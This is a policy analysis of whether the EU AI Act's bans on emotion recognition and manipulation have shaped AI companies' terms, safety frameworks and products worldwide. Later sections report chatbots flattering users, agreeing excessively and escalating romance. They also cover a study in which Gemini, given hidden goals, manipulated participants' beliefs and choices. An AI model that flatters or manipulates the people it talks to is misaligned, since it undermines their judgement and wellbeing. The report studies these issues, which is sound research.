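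More precise rules may follow. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would prohibit dark patterns and regulate addictive design. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes many of its ideas but questions its scope and coherence. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) reports that a separate reform would allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Clearer rules would make it harder for companies to comply only in appearance, but companies would also know exactly which features they could keep outside Europe.

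### Does platform law mark the end of the Brussels effect?

TikTok's content rules were easier to apply worldwide than changes to Apple's app stores, for two reasons. TikTok's moderators and software follow the same text everywhere, so a second version would add work to millions of decisions. The platform also loses little when it removes a few more posts. App stores and payment fees involve large sums, and a company can use customers' accounts to apply different terms in different regions. The right to an appeal or to a feed that doesn't use profiling also applies to individual users, so a company can easily grant it in one place and refuse it in another.

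The emotion ban resembles the second group, because specialist vendors earn money from emotion scores and can control them through an employer's account. A chatbot company's written policy on how its model should behave is more like TikTok's guidelines, because the company uses the policy to train and test a product it offers worldwide. The manipulation bans could spread through such policies even if companies vary notifications and payment screens by country.

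Facebook and other large technology companies were already dividing their services in response to the GDPR, when the Brussels effect was supposedly at its height. Some people conclude from cases like Siri AI that the effect is now over, which exaggerates how much has changed. Still, the DMA's record is a serious problem for Bradford's 2023 suggestion, recounted by Schramm, that the DSA might further increase the EU's power to shape companies' practices worldwide. American threats of retaliation give companies another reason to keep European rules in Europe.

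The claim also concerns only what companies do by choice. Japan's law brought other app stores to iPhones there after Apple had declined to offer them. Britain passed its own law on powerful digital companies in 2024, though it lets a regulator write rules for each company instead of copying the DMA's list. European rules that cost companies a lot of money now seem more likely to spread through foreign legislation than through voluntary adoption.

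## What companies have done about emotion recognition

OpenAI and Microsoft both forbid customers anywhere in the world from using their AI for some kinds of emotion recognition, and OpenAI's rule closely follows the EU's. This is the best direct evidence that companies have spread the emotion ban. But neither company depended on emotion recognition for its income. Companies that sell emotion recognition have mostly kept selling it and left their customers to work out which uses are legal.

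### OpenAI's worldwide rule

The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, as quoted by Technology's Legal Edge, covers "the areas of workplace and education institutions" and exempts uses intended for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) similarly forbid "inference regarding an individual's emotions" at work and in education, unless it is "necessary for medical or safety reasons". The policy applies to everyone who uses OpenAI's services, wherever they are. A manager in Ohio who asks ChatGPT which employees sounded angry therefore breaks OpenAI's terms, even though the AI Act doesn't apply.

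OpenAI probably didn't arrive at this wording independently, since the clause protects employees and students but not customers and has the same two exceptions as Article 5. The clause also appears in a list with other practices that Article 5 restricts, such as social scoring, real-time biometric identification in public places and predicting crimes from someone's profile alone. Another item in the list refers to "data subject consent", a term from European privacy law.

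OpenAI's version is stricter than the original in some ways. It doesn't mention biometric data, so it covers text as well as faces and voices. OpenAI's terms forbid an employer in Lyon from pasting staff emails into ChatGPT and asking who is unhappy, but the European Commission's reading of the ban allows it. OpenAI also requires the inference to be "necessary" for a medical or safety reason, whereas the Act requires only that the use be intended for one.

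According to its changelog, OpenAI updated what it then called its Universal Policies on 29 January 2025, four days before the ban took effect, "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". The entry doesn't name the laws, but the date suggests that the AI Act was one of them. The emotion clause was in place by October 2025 at the latest, because it appears in OpenAI's policy of that month.

OpenAI used "universal" to mean all its products, not all countries. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes how the company had a universal list of rules and further lists for developers and for its store of custom chatbots. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI adopted a single set of rules for all its products. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* notes that these apply to business accounts too. The latest changes, in November 2026, left the emotion clause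 in place. They dealt with other matters, such as the use of OpenAI's models to train rival ones, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

OpenAI did not limit the rule in its main policy to Europe, although it could easily have done so with wording it uses elsewhere. Its help page *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* tells customers to avoid activities that are illegal under the Act "if they are located or established in the EU". OpenAI's newer customer guidance asks them to avoid prohibited practices "where the EU AI Act applies".

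This is de facto spread, at least on paper. It fits the expectation that a developer of general-purpose models, which earns little from emotion scoring, would find a worldwide ban simpler than one limited to Europe.

### Microsoft's broader rule

In February 2025, the month the ban took effect, Microsoft merged three sets of customer rules into one code of conduct for its business AI services. The company says it designed the code to "better align with emerging AI regulations" and gives the AI Act as its example. The code forbids customers from inferring emotional states from people's "physical, physiological, or behavioral characteristics", such as facial expressions or speech patterns.

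That phrase is close to the AI Act's definition of biometric data. Microsoft's rule therefore keeps the Act's limit to biometric data, which OpenAI dropped. Unlike OpenAI's rule, it covers every setting and has no medical or safety exception. A call centre in Lyon may analyse its callers' voices for anger under the AI Act, but not with Microsoft's services. This clause does not prohibit it from using those services to look for anger in written messages.

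Microsoft's code has no general territorial limit, but one clause applies only to the United States, where it bars facial recognition by state and local police. The emotion rule isn't limited to any country, so the company evidently meant it to apply everywhere.

It is much less clear that the AI Act was the cause, because Microsoft began withdrawing emotion recognition nearly three years earlier. In June 2022 it announced that it would retire the features of its Face service that supposedly inferred emotions, along with those that estimated gender, age and other attributes. New customers could no longer get access, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. The company kept the technology for a few accessibility products, such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people.

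Microsoft explained that its researchers had found no agreed definition of "emotions" and no link between facial expression and emotional state that held across regions, groups of people and uses. They had also raised concerns about privacy. The EU later gave much the same scientific reason for its ban. But the draft Act contained no such ban in June 2022, and the European Parliament did not vote to add one until a year later.

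Microsoft's rule for customers was also older than the ban. In September 2024, its *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* prohibited inferring a person's emotional state from their face. The 2025 code extended this to voices and other behaviour, and to Microsoft's business AI services generally. The extension to voices is the part the AI Act most plausibly influenced. Microsoft gave up emotion recognition everywhere, as the GDPR precedent suggested it would, but mostly before there was a European ban to comply with.

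Other companies withdrew for their own reasons. In January 2021, before the Commission had published its first draft of the Act, the American company HireVue, whose software assesses recorded job interviews, announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. HireVue said its analysis of applicants' words had improved so much that analysing their faces added little. It was also under pressure in the United States, where the privacy group EPIC had complained about it to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. EPIC has also warned the US education and justice departments about emotion recognition, according to Biometric Update's *EPIC emotion recognition tech violates EU fundamental rights*.

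Science|Business' *Artificial Intelligence Act restrictions mean make or break* (2023) describes Beyond Emotion, a Hamburg start-up whose picture frame watches elderly people's faces and alerts relatives to strong negative emotions. The company turned down a call centre that wanted to monitor its employees' concentration. Co-founder Hanne Butting said the company had "concerns about guaranteeing its responsible use".

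These cases make it harder to credit the AI Act when a company drops emotion recognition, because doubts about the science, complaints from campaigners and better alternatives were already pushing companies to drop it. OpenAI's clause protects fewer people than Microsoft's complete withdrawal, but it is stronger evidence of European influence because only the AI Act explains why the clause covers what it does.

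### Google and Amazon still offer the feature

Amazon and Google have each kept a tool that labels the emotions on a face. Amazon's is part of Rekognition, an image-analysis service from its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A customer sends a picture and receives labels such as "happy", "angry", "calm" or "fear", each with a confidence score from 0 to 100. *Emotion*, AWS's documentation for the feature, tells customers not to use it in ways that break the AI Act "or any other applicable law".

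OpenAI applies the European rule to all its customers, while Amazon's sentence refers customers to the law that already binds them. An employer in Ohio may still use Rekognition to score its employees' faces for emotion, as long as no local law prevents it. Amazon needs only that one sentence to offer the product under different rules in different places. Amazon's general policy for AI customers contains no rule on emotions, and AWS (2025) makes customers responsible for complying with the AI Act.

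Amazon adds that its labels describe facial expressions and are "not a determination of the person's internal emotional state". It explains that someone who pretends to look sad may not be sad. The European Commission similarly distinguishes noticing a smile from concluding that the person is happy. But the label "happy" is itself such a conclusion, so an employer in Europe would be unwise to rely on the disclaimer. UC Today reports that some vendors are nevertheless relying on the difference between detecting expressions and inferring emotions.

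Google's image-analysis service rates how likely a face is to show joy, sorrow, anger or surprise, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google Cloud's *Detecting faces* describes the feature in German and invites new customers to try it, so Google has not withdrawn it from Europe. It doesn't have to, because customers there can still lawfully use the feature outside work and education.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids illegal activity and tracking people without their consent, but it has no rule on emotions. Google last changed it in December 2024, seven weeks before the European ban took effect. heise online's *Questionable* reports that Google has also released PaliGemma 2, a model that can recognise emotions in pictures. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers, where Google cannot see how they use it.

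| | Where the rule applies | Settings | Kind of data | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU emotion ban** | EU | Work and education | Biometric, according to the Commission | Medical or safety reasons |
| **OpenAI** | Worldwide | Work and education | Any | Medical or safety reasons |
| **Microsoft** | Worldwide | All | Faces, voices and other physical or behavioural characteristics | None specific to emotions |
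| **Amazon** | Wherever the AI Act or another law forbids the use | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| **Google's generative AI** | No rule on emotions, only a general ban on illegal use | | | |

Four large American companies that all sell in Europe have responded in three different ways. Limiting by contract where a product can be used costs each of them almost nothing, so they should have responded more alike if the cost of a second version had determined their choices. Microsoft had already rejected the technology, whereas Amazon and Google still had a product to protect.

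### Companies that specialise in emotion recognition

The prospect of a ban hurt MorphCast long before the Act became law. The company's software reads viewers' emotions from their faces while they watch a video. In June 2023, when MorphCast was still an Italian start-up, its founder, Stefano Bargagni, told Science|Business that the company faced "the threat of extinction". Major clients had halted projects because they feared damage to their brands, and investors had become reluctant.

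This is unusually direct evidence that a European ban can raise *R*, the reputational and legal cost of selling a product, even for uses it doesn't cover. Much of MorphCast's business was in entertainment and advertising rather than monitoring employees. But Bargagni was campaigning against the restrictions and had reason to stress the damage, and did not say whether any of the nervous clients were outside Europe.

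MorphCast responded by leaving the European market. By September 2025 it was an American corporation based in California and was telling customers that it did not offer its services in "certain jurisdictions" (MorphCast, 2025). These almost certainly included the EU, because the company announced in May 2026 that it had "resumed" sales there (MorphCast, 2026). In the meantime it kept serving customers elsewhere, as the sceptics would expect of a company whose main product the Act restricts.

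The emotion ban did not change between MorphCast's departure and its return, so it cannot explain the return. The company mentions proposals to delay the Act's high-risk duties, which apply to emotion recognition outside work and education. It also stresses that it has not retrained its model or changed its purpose since before the Act came into force. It may be trying to benefit from a transitional rule that applies the high-risk duties to older systems only if their design changes significantly. The rule does not protect vendors from the ban, but it gives them a reason not to redesign their products, and the theory of de facto spread depends on vendors doing so.

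MorphCast now forbids uses that break the AI Act and leaves it to customers to comply. It can do little to check whether they do, because its software runs by default on the user's device and sends no images of faces to the company.

The Canadian company NuraLogix makes DeepAffex, software that estimates anxiety and stress from a video of someone's face. NuraLogix's *EU AI Act Notice* requires customers to keep records of how they use these measurements, pass the same requirements on to anyone they supply, and report any prohibited use.

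NuraLogix's notice is ambiguous about where the ban applies. One sentence bars customers from inferring emotions at work or in education unless a medical or safety exception is "legally available", and it mentions no territory. But the text that customers must show the person on camera describes such measurements as prohibited "in the European Union". An employer in Toronto could reasonably conclude that the ban applies only in Europe. NuraLogix could have written a plainly worldwide rule, as OpenAI did.

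Vendors also have the technical means to treat Europe separately. Realeyes, which measures people's attention and emotional reactions, gives customers a web address labelled "eu" for its emotion service, according to its technical documentation. Companies often run regional servers to keep personal data in Europe or to make a service faster, so the address isn't evidence of a response to the ban. But a vendor that already has a European server can conveniently switch a feature off there.

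According to UC Today, a handful of vendors quietly removed sentiment and engagement scores from the European versions of their products in the 18 months before April 2026, but kept transcription and summaries. If true, this would be a clear case of differentiation. However, the article names none of the vendors and is strongly critical of the industry, so the claim needs confirmation.

Customers may also apply the rules only in the EU. Harvard University's *EU AI Act Prohibited Use Cases*, a guide for staff, describes the banned practices as prohibited "within the European Union". Harvard presents the ban as a matter of complying with a foreign law, though American universities could adopt the same rule for their own students.

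### The late launch of Advanced Voice

People often cite OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk aloud with ChatGPT, as a product that the emotion ban delayed. OpenAI finished releasing it to paying customers in late September 2024, except in the EU, Britain, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Journalists suspected that the AI Act was the cause, because the system might recognise emotions in a voice. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) repeated reports that OpenAI itself had given the Act as the reason.

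OpenAI denied this when asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Advanced Voice mode is unavailable in the EU* (2024) quotes the company saying that some places "require additional external reviews before launching new products". OpenAI also said that the Act had not yet been enacted. In fact, the Act had been in force since August, though its ban on emotion recognition would not apply for another four months.

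The launch pattern supports the denial. People in Britain and Switzerland also had to wait, although the AI Act doesn't apply there. All the excluded countries have privacy laws similar to the GDPR, so a privacy review would explain the list better. Within the EU, OpenAI began with its business and education accounts and made individual subscribers wait longer. A company worried about a ban on emotion recognition at work and in education would have started with individual subscribers.

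The delay was also short, at about four weeks. OpenAI released the feature to individual subscribers in the EU on 22 October 2024, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024). OpenAI had shown the underlying model recognising emotions in faces that May, but the version it released in September could not process images or video in any country. The episode is therefore poor evidence about the emotion ban, although it is good evidence that companies launch products later in Europe.

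### Scoring transcripts instead of voices

Call centres can assess how their agents come across by analysing their words instead of their voices. Genesys, a large supplier of call-centre software, sells a feature that rates agents' "empathy and emotional intelligence" from call transcripts. In *How does the EU emotion AI ban affect customer sentiment analysis*, Genesys argues that this falls outside the ban because it uses no biometric data.

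EdgeTier, which sells a similar feature, gives a second argument. Its software looks for phrases that count as good customer service, such as "I understand how you feel", and labels them as empathetic. It doesn't try to work out what the agent feels, so a bored agent who recites the right words will score well.

The second argument matters because the first depends on the Commission's non-binding reading of the Act. If the Court of Justice ruled that the ban covers text, EdgeTier could still say that it checks agents' wording, not their emotions. Genesys would find that harder to argue because it advertises an assessment of emotional intelligence, though it could reply that emotional intelligence is a skill, not a feeling. EdgeTier also points out that human supervisors decide what to do with the scores, but the ban has no exception for human review.

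Neither Genesys nor EdgeTier says it replaced voice analysis with text analysis because of the ban. They may only be defending products they already sold. But the ban gives all vendors a reason to prefer text, because they can sell the same transcript analysis in Lyon and Manila without having to turn it off in Europe or limit by contract where customers use it.

This could help the ban spread in a narrow sense. In the earlier example, a company with foreign profits of €40 million lost €2 million a year by dropping voice-based scores for employees. If three quarters of the customers it would have lost accepted scores from transcripts, its annual loss, *L*, would fall to €0.5 million. The company would then need far less pressure from customers or campaigners to drop the voice scores everywhere.

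Employees would gain little from that kind of spread. Software would no longer check the voice of an agent in Manila for irritation, but it would check every sentence they spoke for warmth. Their employer could still use the result to decide who gets a bonus. Text analysis at least avoids the doubtful inference of feelings from tone of voice, and an agent can see which phrase lowered their score. It may still treat people unfairly, for example if they are polite in ways the software wasn't built to detect.

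OpenAI's policy covers emotions inferred from text, so it would restrict some of these products if a vendor built them on OpenAI's models. Whether the policy covers a score for empathetic phrasing is as unclear as whether the Act does.

### Whether companies enforce their terms

A company can change its terms without changing how its products are used at work. Microsoft retired emotion detection from its Face service, so customers could no longer get emotion scores from it. OpenAI added the clause to its terms, but its models could still guess from a message that the writer was upset. OpenAI could hardly remove that ability, because a chatbot needs it to respond kindly.

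The large companies claim the power to enforce their terms. OpenAI says it monitors use, and customers who break its rules can lose access. Microsoft can also cut customers off, and it requires them to apply before using some sensitive services, including facial recognition. AWS may ask customers how they intend to use its AI. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated checks and human review. But none of the four companies says how many customers it has stopped from inferring emotions, or gives an example.

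OpenAI's rule is particularly hard to enforce because it depends on the setting. If a company sends a transcript to OpenAI's model and asks how angry each speaker is, the request may not show whether the speakers are employees, customers or characters in a play. OpenAI once reviewed applications before they launched, but in November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register them and has since relied on monitoring. It may also grant particular partners exceptions to some of its rules. Microsoft's rule is easier to enforce because a request to infer emotion from a voice breaks it whoever is speaking.

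The people the rules protect would struggle to report a breach. A worker in Ohio may know that a dashboard rates their mood but not whose model it uses. Even if they found out and OpenAI closed the employer's account, the employer could switch to Amazon Rekognition, whose terms allow the same use wherever it is legal.

Experience in Europe suggests that a contract clause alone won't change much. UC Today claims, again without naming any, that many vendors were still selling emotion scores for call-centre agents to European customers in April 2026, more than a year after the ban took effect, despite risking the AI Act's highest fines. If even some vendors and employers ignored the ban despite those fines, employers outside Europe have little reason to fear a clause when the worst consequence of breaking it is losing an account.

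## What companies have done about manipulation

The AI Act has influenced what large AI companies write about manipulation, and perhaps some of what they test, and these effects apply worldwide. There is much less evidence that its manipulation bans have changed how chatbots behave outside Europe. The best-documented changes to chatbots followed lawsuits, press reports and users' complaints, mostly in the United States.

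### Contract terms

Microsoft's worldwide code of conduct for its business AI services has a clause corresponding to each of the two European bans on manipulation. The clause on vulnerable people is so close to Article 5(1)(b) that Microsoft very likely took the wording from there. It lists age, disability and a person's social or economic situation, and it applies when the "objective, or the effect" is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

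However, the clause on vulnerabilities adds almost nothing to what Microsoft already forbids. Another item in the same list bans any use that "can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". A lender in Ohio that used Microsoft's AI to target desperate borrowers would break that rule even without the clause. So although the clause strongly suggests that the Act influenced Microsoft's wording, it is weak evidence that the Act protects anyone.

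Microsoft's clause on techniques differs more from the Act. It forbids customers to deceive people, or to use subliminal techniques with the intent to manipulate someone in a way that causes harm. Unlike the Act, it does not require the harm to be significant or the victim to have become less able to make an informed decision. But its ban on subliminal techniques is narrower because it requires intent, while the Act also covers systems that distort behaviour unintentionally. The clause also omits techniques that are manipulative without being subliminal or deceptive, such as a chatbot openly playing on a user's guilt.

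OpenAI has a much broader rule. Its customers may not use its services "to manipulate or deceive people" or "to exploit people's vulnerabilities", whatever those vulnerabilities are. A customer's companion app that exploited loneliness would break this rule, although loneliness is not among the vulnerabilities the Act lists.

| | What it covers | Is intent required? | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
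| **Article 5(1)(a)** | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | No, according to the Commission | Significant, and caused or reasonably likely |
| **Microsoft on techniques** | Deception and subliminal techniques | Yes, for subliminal techniques | Any |
| **Article 5(1)(b)** | Exploiting age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | No | Significant, and caused or reasonably likely |
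| **Microsoft on vulnerabilities** | The same | No | The same |
| **OpenAI** | Manipulating or deceiving people, or exploiting any vulnerability | Not stated | None |

OpenAI's rule against manipulation and deception is weaker evidence of European influence than its clause on emotions, because a company could have written it without knowing about the AI Act. The rule is also too broad to enforce as written, since it would cover someone who asks ChatGPT for a polite but false excuse to miss a party. OpenAI's examples, which include fraud, impersonation, academic cheating and election interference, suggest what it has in mind, but none of them resembles a companion app that makes people dependent on it.

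OpenAI's help page on the AI Act describes the manipulation ban inaccurately. OpenAI tells customers that the ban covers techniques "intended to" distort behaviour, and leaves out the word "significant" before "harm". A customer who relied on this might think that a chatbot was lawful in Europe if it had learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it to.

Terms like these govern only what customers do with a model. How ChatGPT treats someone who talks to it directly depends on how OpenAI trains and tests it.

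### A duty attached to the model

A developer usually trains a general-purpose model once and offers it in every market. If a law makes the developer examine the model itself, the findings therefore apply everywhere it sells the model, and any fault it corrects in training is corrected for all its customers. By contrast, a vendor can comply country by country with a law that restricts how employers use software.

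The AI Act contains a duty of this kind in its rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most powerful ones. These rules are separate from Article 5 and began to apply on 2 August 2025. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice, and companies that sign it can demonstrate compliance with the rules by following it, according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's page about the code.

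Signatories must always assess four risks, according to the Georgetown University research centre CSET: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, aimed at large numbers of people or at those who make important decisions. The chapter focuses particularly on long conversations and on influence that people can't reasonably detect.

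Before releasing a model in the EU, a signatory must analyse each risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again. But the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it reports to the EU's AI Office on how it applied them.

The code and the manipulation bans deal with different kinds of harm. The code is meant for cases such as a chatbot misleading 0.5% of 10 million voters into changing sides. Those 50,000 votes could decide a close election, even if no voter suffered significant harm. The bans would probably cover a companion app that drove one lonely user to suicide, but the code's definition of harmful manipulation would not, because the app targeted neither a large population nor an important decision-maker. The code does mention public mental health among the further risks companies should consider.

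Most of the large Western developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety chapter, so it has also agreed to assess manipulation. Euronews reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation. Meta must still meet the Act's own duties.

The Commission's list doesn't include any leading Chinese developer, or Character.AI or Replika, two of the best-known companion apps. The safety chapter covers developers of the most advanced models, and its chairs assumed there would be only 5 to 15 of them. A company that builds a companion app on someone else's model has no duty under the chapter, even if its own instructions make the model manipulative.

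The duty requires an assessment before a model reaches the European market, but companies often launch products elsewhere first. A developer could therefore release a model in the United States before assessing it for manipulation and still follow the code.

### What developers added to their safety frameworks

The largest developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they look for in a new model and how they will respond if they find any. These frameworks usually apply to a model wherever the company sells it, so a European rule that changed them would also affect users outside Europe.

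In April 2025, ten weeks after the manipulation bans took effect, **OpenAI** said it would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. It would rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models. OpenAI evidently did not think the bans made those tests necessary.

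One safety researcher thought the decision reasonable, because the risk is hard to measure before release and less clear-cut than the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. Courtney Radsch of Brookings disagreed, saying that the danger depends on the audience and that persuasion could be an existential danger to some people, such as children.

OpenAI later brought manipulation back in another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy the EU's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI probably included manipulation because of the European code, since the Californian law does not count it among its catastrophic risks. OpenAI's definition also repeats the code's phrase about the "strategic distortion" of human behaviour.

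However, OpenAI did little more than name the risk. It describes three levels of danger for cyberattacks, with examples of what a model at each level could do, but sets no levels for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It took a similar position in April 2025. The European code led OpenAI to include manipulation in its documents again, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has also resumed testing for it.

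**Anthropic**, which makes the chatbot Claude, followed a similar path. In December 2025 it announced a compliance framework for the Californian law in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The announcement listed weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. By July 2026 Anthropic was describing the same framework as covering harmful manipulation too. It says the framework serves the Californian law and unnamed "other regulatory requirements". Anthropic may have added manipulation after December, or the framework may have covered it from the start.

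Anthropic also has a voluntary safety policy, which it says reflects its own view of best practice. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of AI research, but not manipulation. Both companies therefore include manipulation in the document they wrote for regulators, but not among the main dangers in their own frameworks. This is what one would expect if they included it more because of regulation than because of their own worries.

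**Google** is different because it added manipulation to its main framework. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, announced the change on 22 September 2025, about seven weeks after the Commission named the first signatories of the code. The timing is consistent with European influence, but Google DeepMind attributed the change to research, work with outside experts and experience with earlier versions. Its researchers had also published a classification of AI manipulation in 2024, before the EU's experts had drafted the code. Google might well have added the category anyway.

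The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important settings, enough to make severe, large-scale harm more likely. Like OpenAI, Google calls its approach exploratory, but it does test for this ability before release. The threshold is far higher than the one in the manipulation bans, which a system can cross by seriously harming one person.

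Other developers mentioned manipulation or related risks before the code existed. Google DeepMind's researchers cite documents that Meta and Anthropic published in 2024. Meta's document is particularly hard to attribute to the code, since Meta later refused to sign the code.

These frameworks are vague partly because nobody has agreed on how much manipulation is too much. The evaluation group METR published an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) to show developers how they might follow the code. For cyberattacks, it proposes a measurable limit, based on whether a model can solve half of the problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. For manipulation, it has only a bracketed note that someone should define a limit.

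### How Google tested Gemini

The most detailed published test is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of its Gemini 3 Pro model. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, and involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India.

Participants first rated their view on a question from 0 to 100. The researchers then divided them among three conditions:

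- Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Some talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive people or invent facts.
- A control group read information cards, which also favoured one side, and did not talk to a model.

Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then rated their view again and faced two decisions with real consequences, one of which involved money. The researchers explained the experiment to them afterwards and checked that they had understood.

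The model could manipulate when told to, and it changed both people's beliefs and their behaviour. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work, reports that the model used manipulative tactics most when instructed to and was least effective on health. But the number of tactics a model used did not consistently predict how far people changed their minds, so a developer can't assume that a model is safer because it produces fewer manipulative sentences.

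The experiments show more clearly that the model can influence people than how much of that influence is manipulation. The researchers measured any change of mind, including one produced by a good argument. The control group read cards instead of having a conversation, so some of the difference between the groups may come from talking to something that replies.

The study cites Article 5 and the code mainly to explain why it uses a wider definition. EU law focuses on harmful outcomes, while the researchers also treat the attempt to bypass someone's judgement as a harm in itself. They did this because they could not ethically cause participants significant harm, and because a developer can observe a model's attempts before release more easily than their eventual effects. Small harms to individuals may also add up across a society.

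None of the three countries is in the EU, which suggests that Google didn't run the study mainly to satisfy European regulators. The researchers also found significant differences between the countries and warn that results from one region may not hold in another. A duty attached to a model sold worldwide may therefore not protect everyone equally, because a test on Germans might miss a tactic that works on Indians.

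Google has published the materials so that others can repeat the experiments, but it doesn't have to change the product because of the results. Its framework requires it to add safeguards only if Gemini comes close to causing severe harm on a large scale.

### Companion chatbots and recommender systems

Developers learn little about companion apps from tests like Google's, because dangers such as dependence usually build up over many messages. In *Affective AI Safety* (2026), Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues argue that emotional harm from AI often develops over weeks or months, while most safety tests examine a single answer. They surveyed existing safety frameworks and concluded that these address such harm narrowly or not at all.

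They also cite an analysis of conversations with people who had come to some harm. Chatbots flattered or agreed with users excessively in more than 70% of messages, and were more likely to escalate romance once a user had introduced it. Because the analysis looked only at these people, it can't show how common the problem is. It does suggest that a company would have to change how its model responds to affection and agreement over a long relationship.

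Microsoft's terms address part of this by forbidding customers to use its AI services to create erotic or romantic chatbots. The AI Act is a poor explanation for this rule, because the Commission accepts that a companion app can be lawful. OpenAI's policy has no equivalent rule for adults. Its latest version, which took effect in November 2026, clarified its protections for teenagers. It forbids sexual or violent role play involving minors and promoting unhealthy dieting to them.

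Several companies have also changed their own chatbots, for reasons that had little visible connection with Europe:

- **OpenAI** withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, within days of its release, after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback in training.
- **Meta** said in August 2025 that it was retraining its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and discussions of self-harm. Reuters had just reported that the company's internal guidelines allowed romantic chats with children.
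- **OpenAI** introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company in California.
- **Character.AI** announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. It faced lawsuits from American families, and mentioned press reports and questions from regulators.

None of the companies gave the AI Act as its reason. Lawyers at all three would have known about the manipulation bans, which protect children in particular, so the bans may have made the changes a little easier to approve. But the changes closely followed events in the United States, and nothing comparable happened in Europe at the time. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission also demanded information from seven companies about how their companion chatbots affect children, which gave them another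 reason to act. Since January 2026 California's law on companion chatbots has made some of the protections compulsory there. If companies extend those protections to other countries, they will be spreading a Californian rule.

OpenAI's withdrawn update nevertheless supports the idea that manipulation bans are easy to apply worldwide. The flattery came from training, few users wanted it, and OpenAI removed it for everyone instead of keeping the flattering version in some countries. We would expect a company to do this when *L*, the profit it would lose abroad, is close to zero. But Europe would find it hard to claim credit for such a change, because OpenAI had enough reason to make it without a ban.

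Character.AI's decision is harder to explain by low costs, since teenagers were a visible part of its audience. The threat from American courts raised *R*, the reputational and legal cost of carrying on, in the company's home market, so it had a reason to protect American children without pressure from European regulators.

Recommender systems offer even less evidence that the manipulation bans have changed what companies do. The EU's main cases about addictive feeds rest on the Digital Services Act, so if TikTok or Meta changed its feeds worldwide in response, the change would be mostly due to that act.

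The closest a European rule has come to changing a companion app worldwide was in February 2023, before the AI Act existed. Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to order Replika's American developer to stop processing Italian users' data, because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Within days, Replika stopped holding erotic conversations with users in other countries too. The timing suggests that the order contributed, although the company's founder said the app had never been intended for such conversations. Many users were distressed by the sudden change, and within months the company reversed it for people who had joined beforehand.

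## Whether enforcement and political pressure make the bans costly to ignore

Replika's developer changed its app within days of an order from one national regulator. Article 5 of the AI Act carries larger fines than the privacy law behind that order, but hardly any authority could impose them during its first eighteen months, and no fine was publicly known by early December 2026. Weak enforcement in Europe also limits what can spread, because a vendor that doesn't remove emotion scores from its product there has no compliant version to sell elsewhere.

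### Who can enforce the bans

The emotion ban and the manipulation bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules on enforcing them began to apply only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the list of bans. When the Commission adopted the review in May 2026, governments were still choosing their enforcement authorities. Some compliance websites described fines or formal notices from early 2026, but these accounts are hard to believe because the enforcement rules did not yet apply and the websites named neither the company nor the regulator. The delay may explain why vendors were still selling emotion scores for European call-centre agents in April 2026, as UC Today claimed.

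Governments had until August 2025 to name the authorities the AI Act requires, and many missed the deadline. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Three of the eight, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, had yet to finalise their choice, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. In mid-June the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu counted nine states that had named both required kinds of authority, twelve that had partly done so and six that had named none. Ireland, by contrast, had designated some 15 authorities by September 2025.

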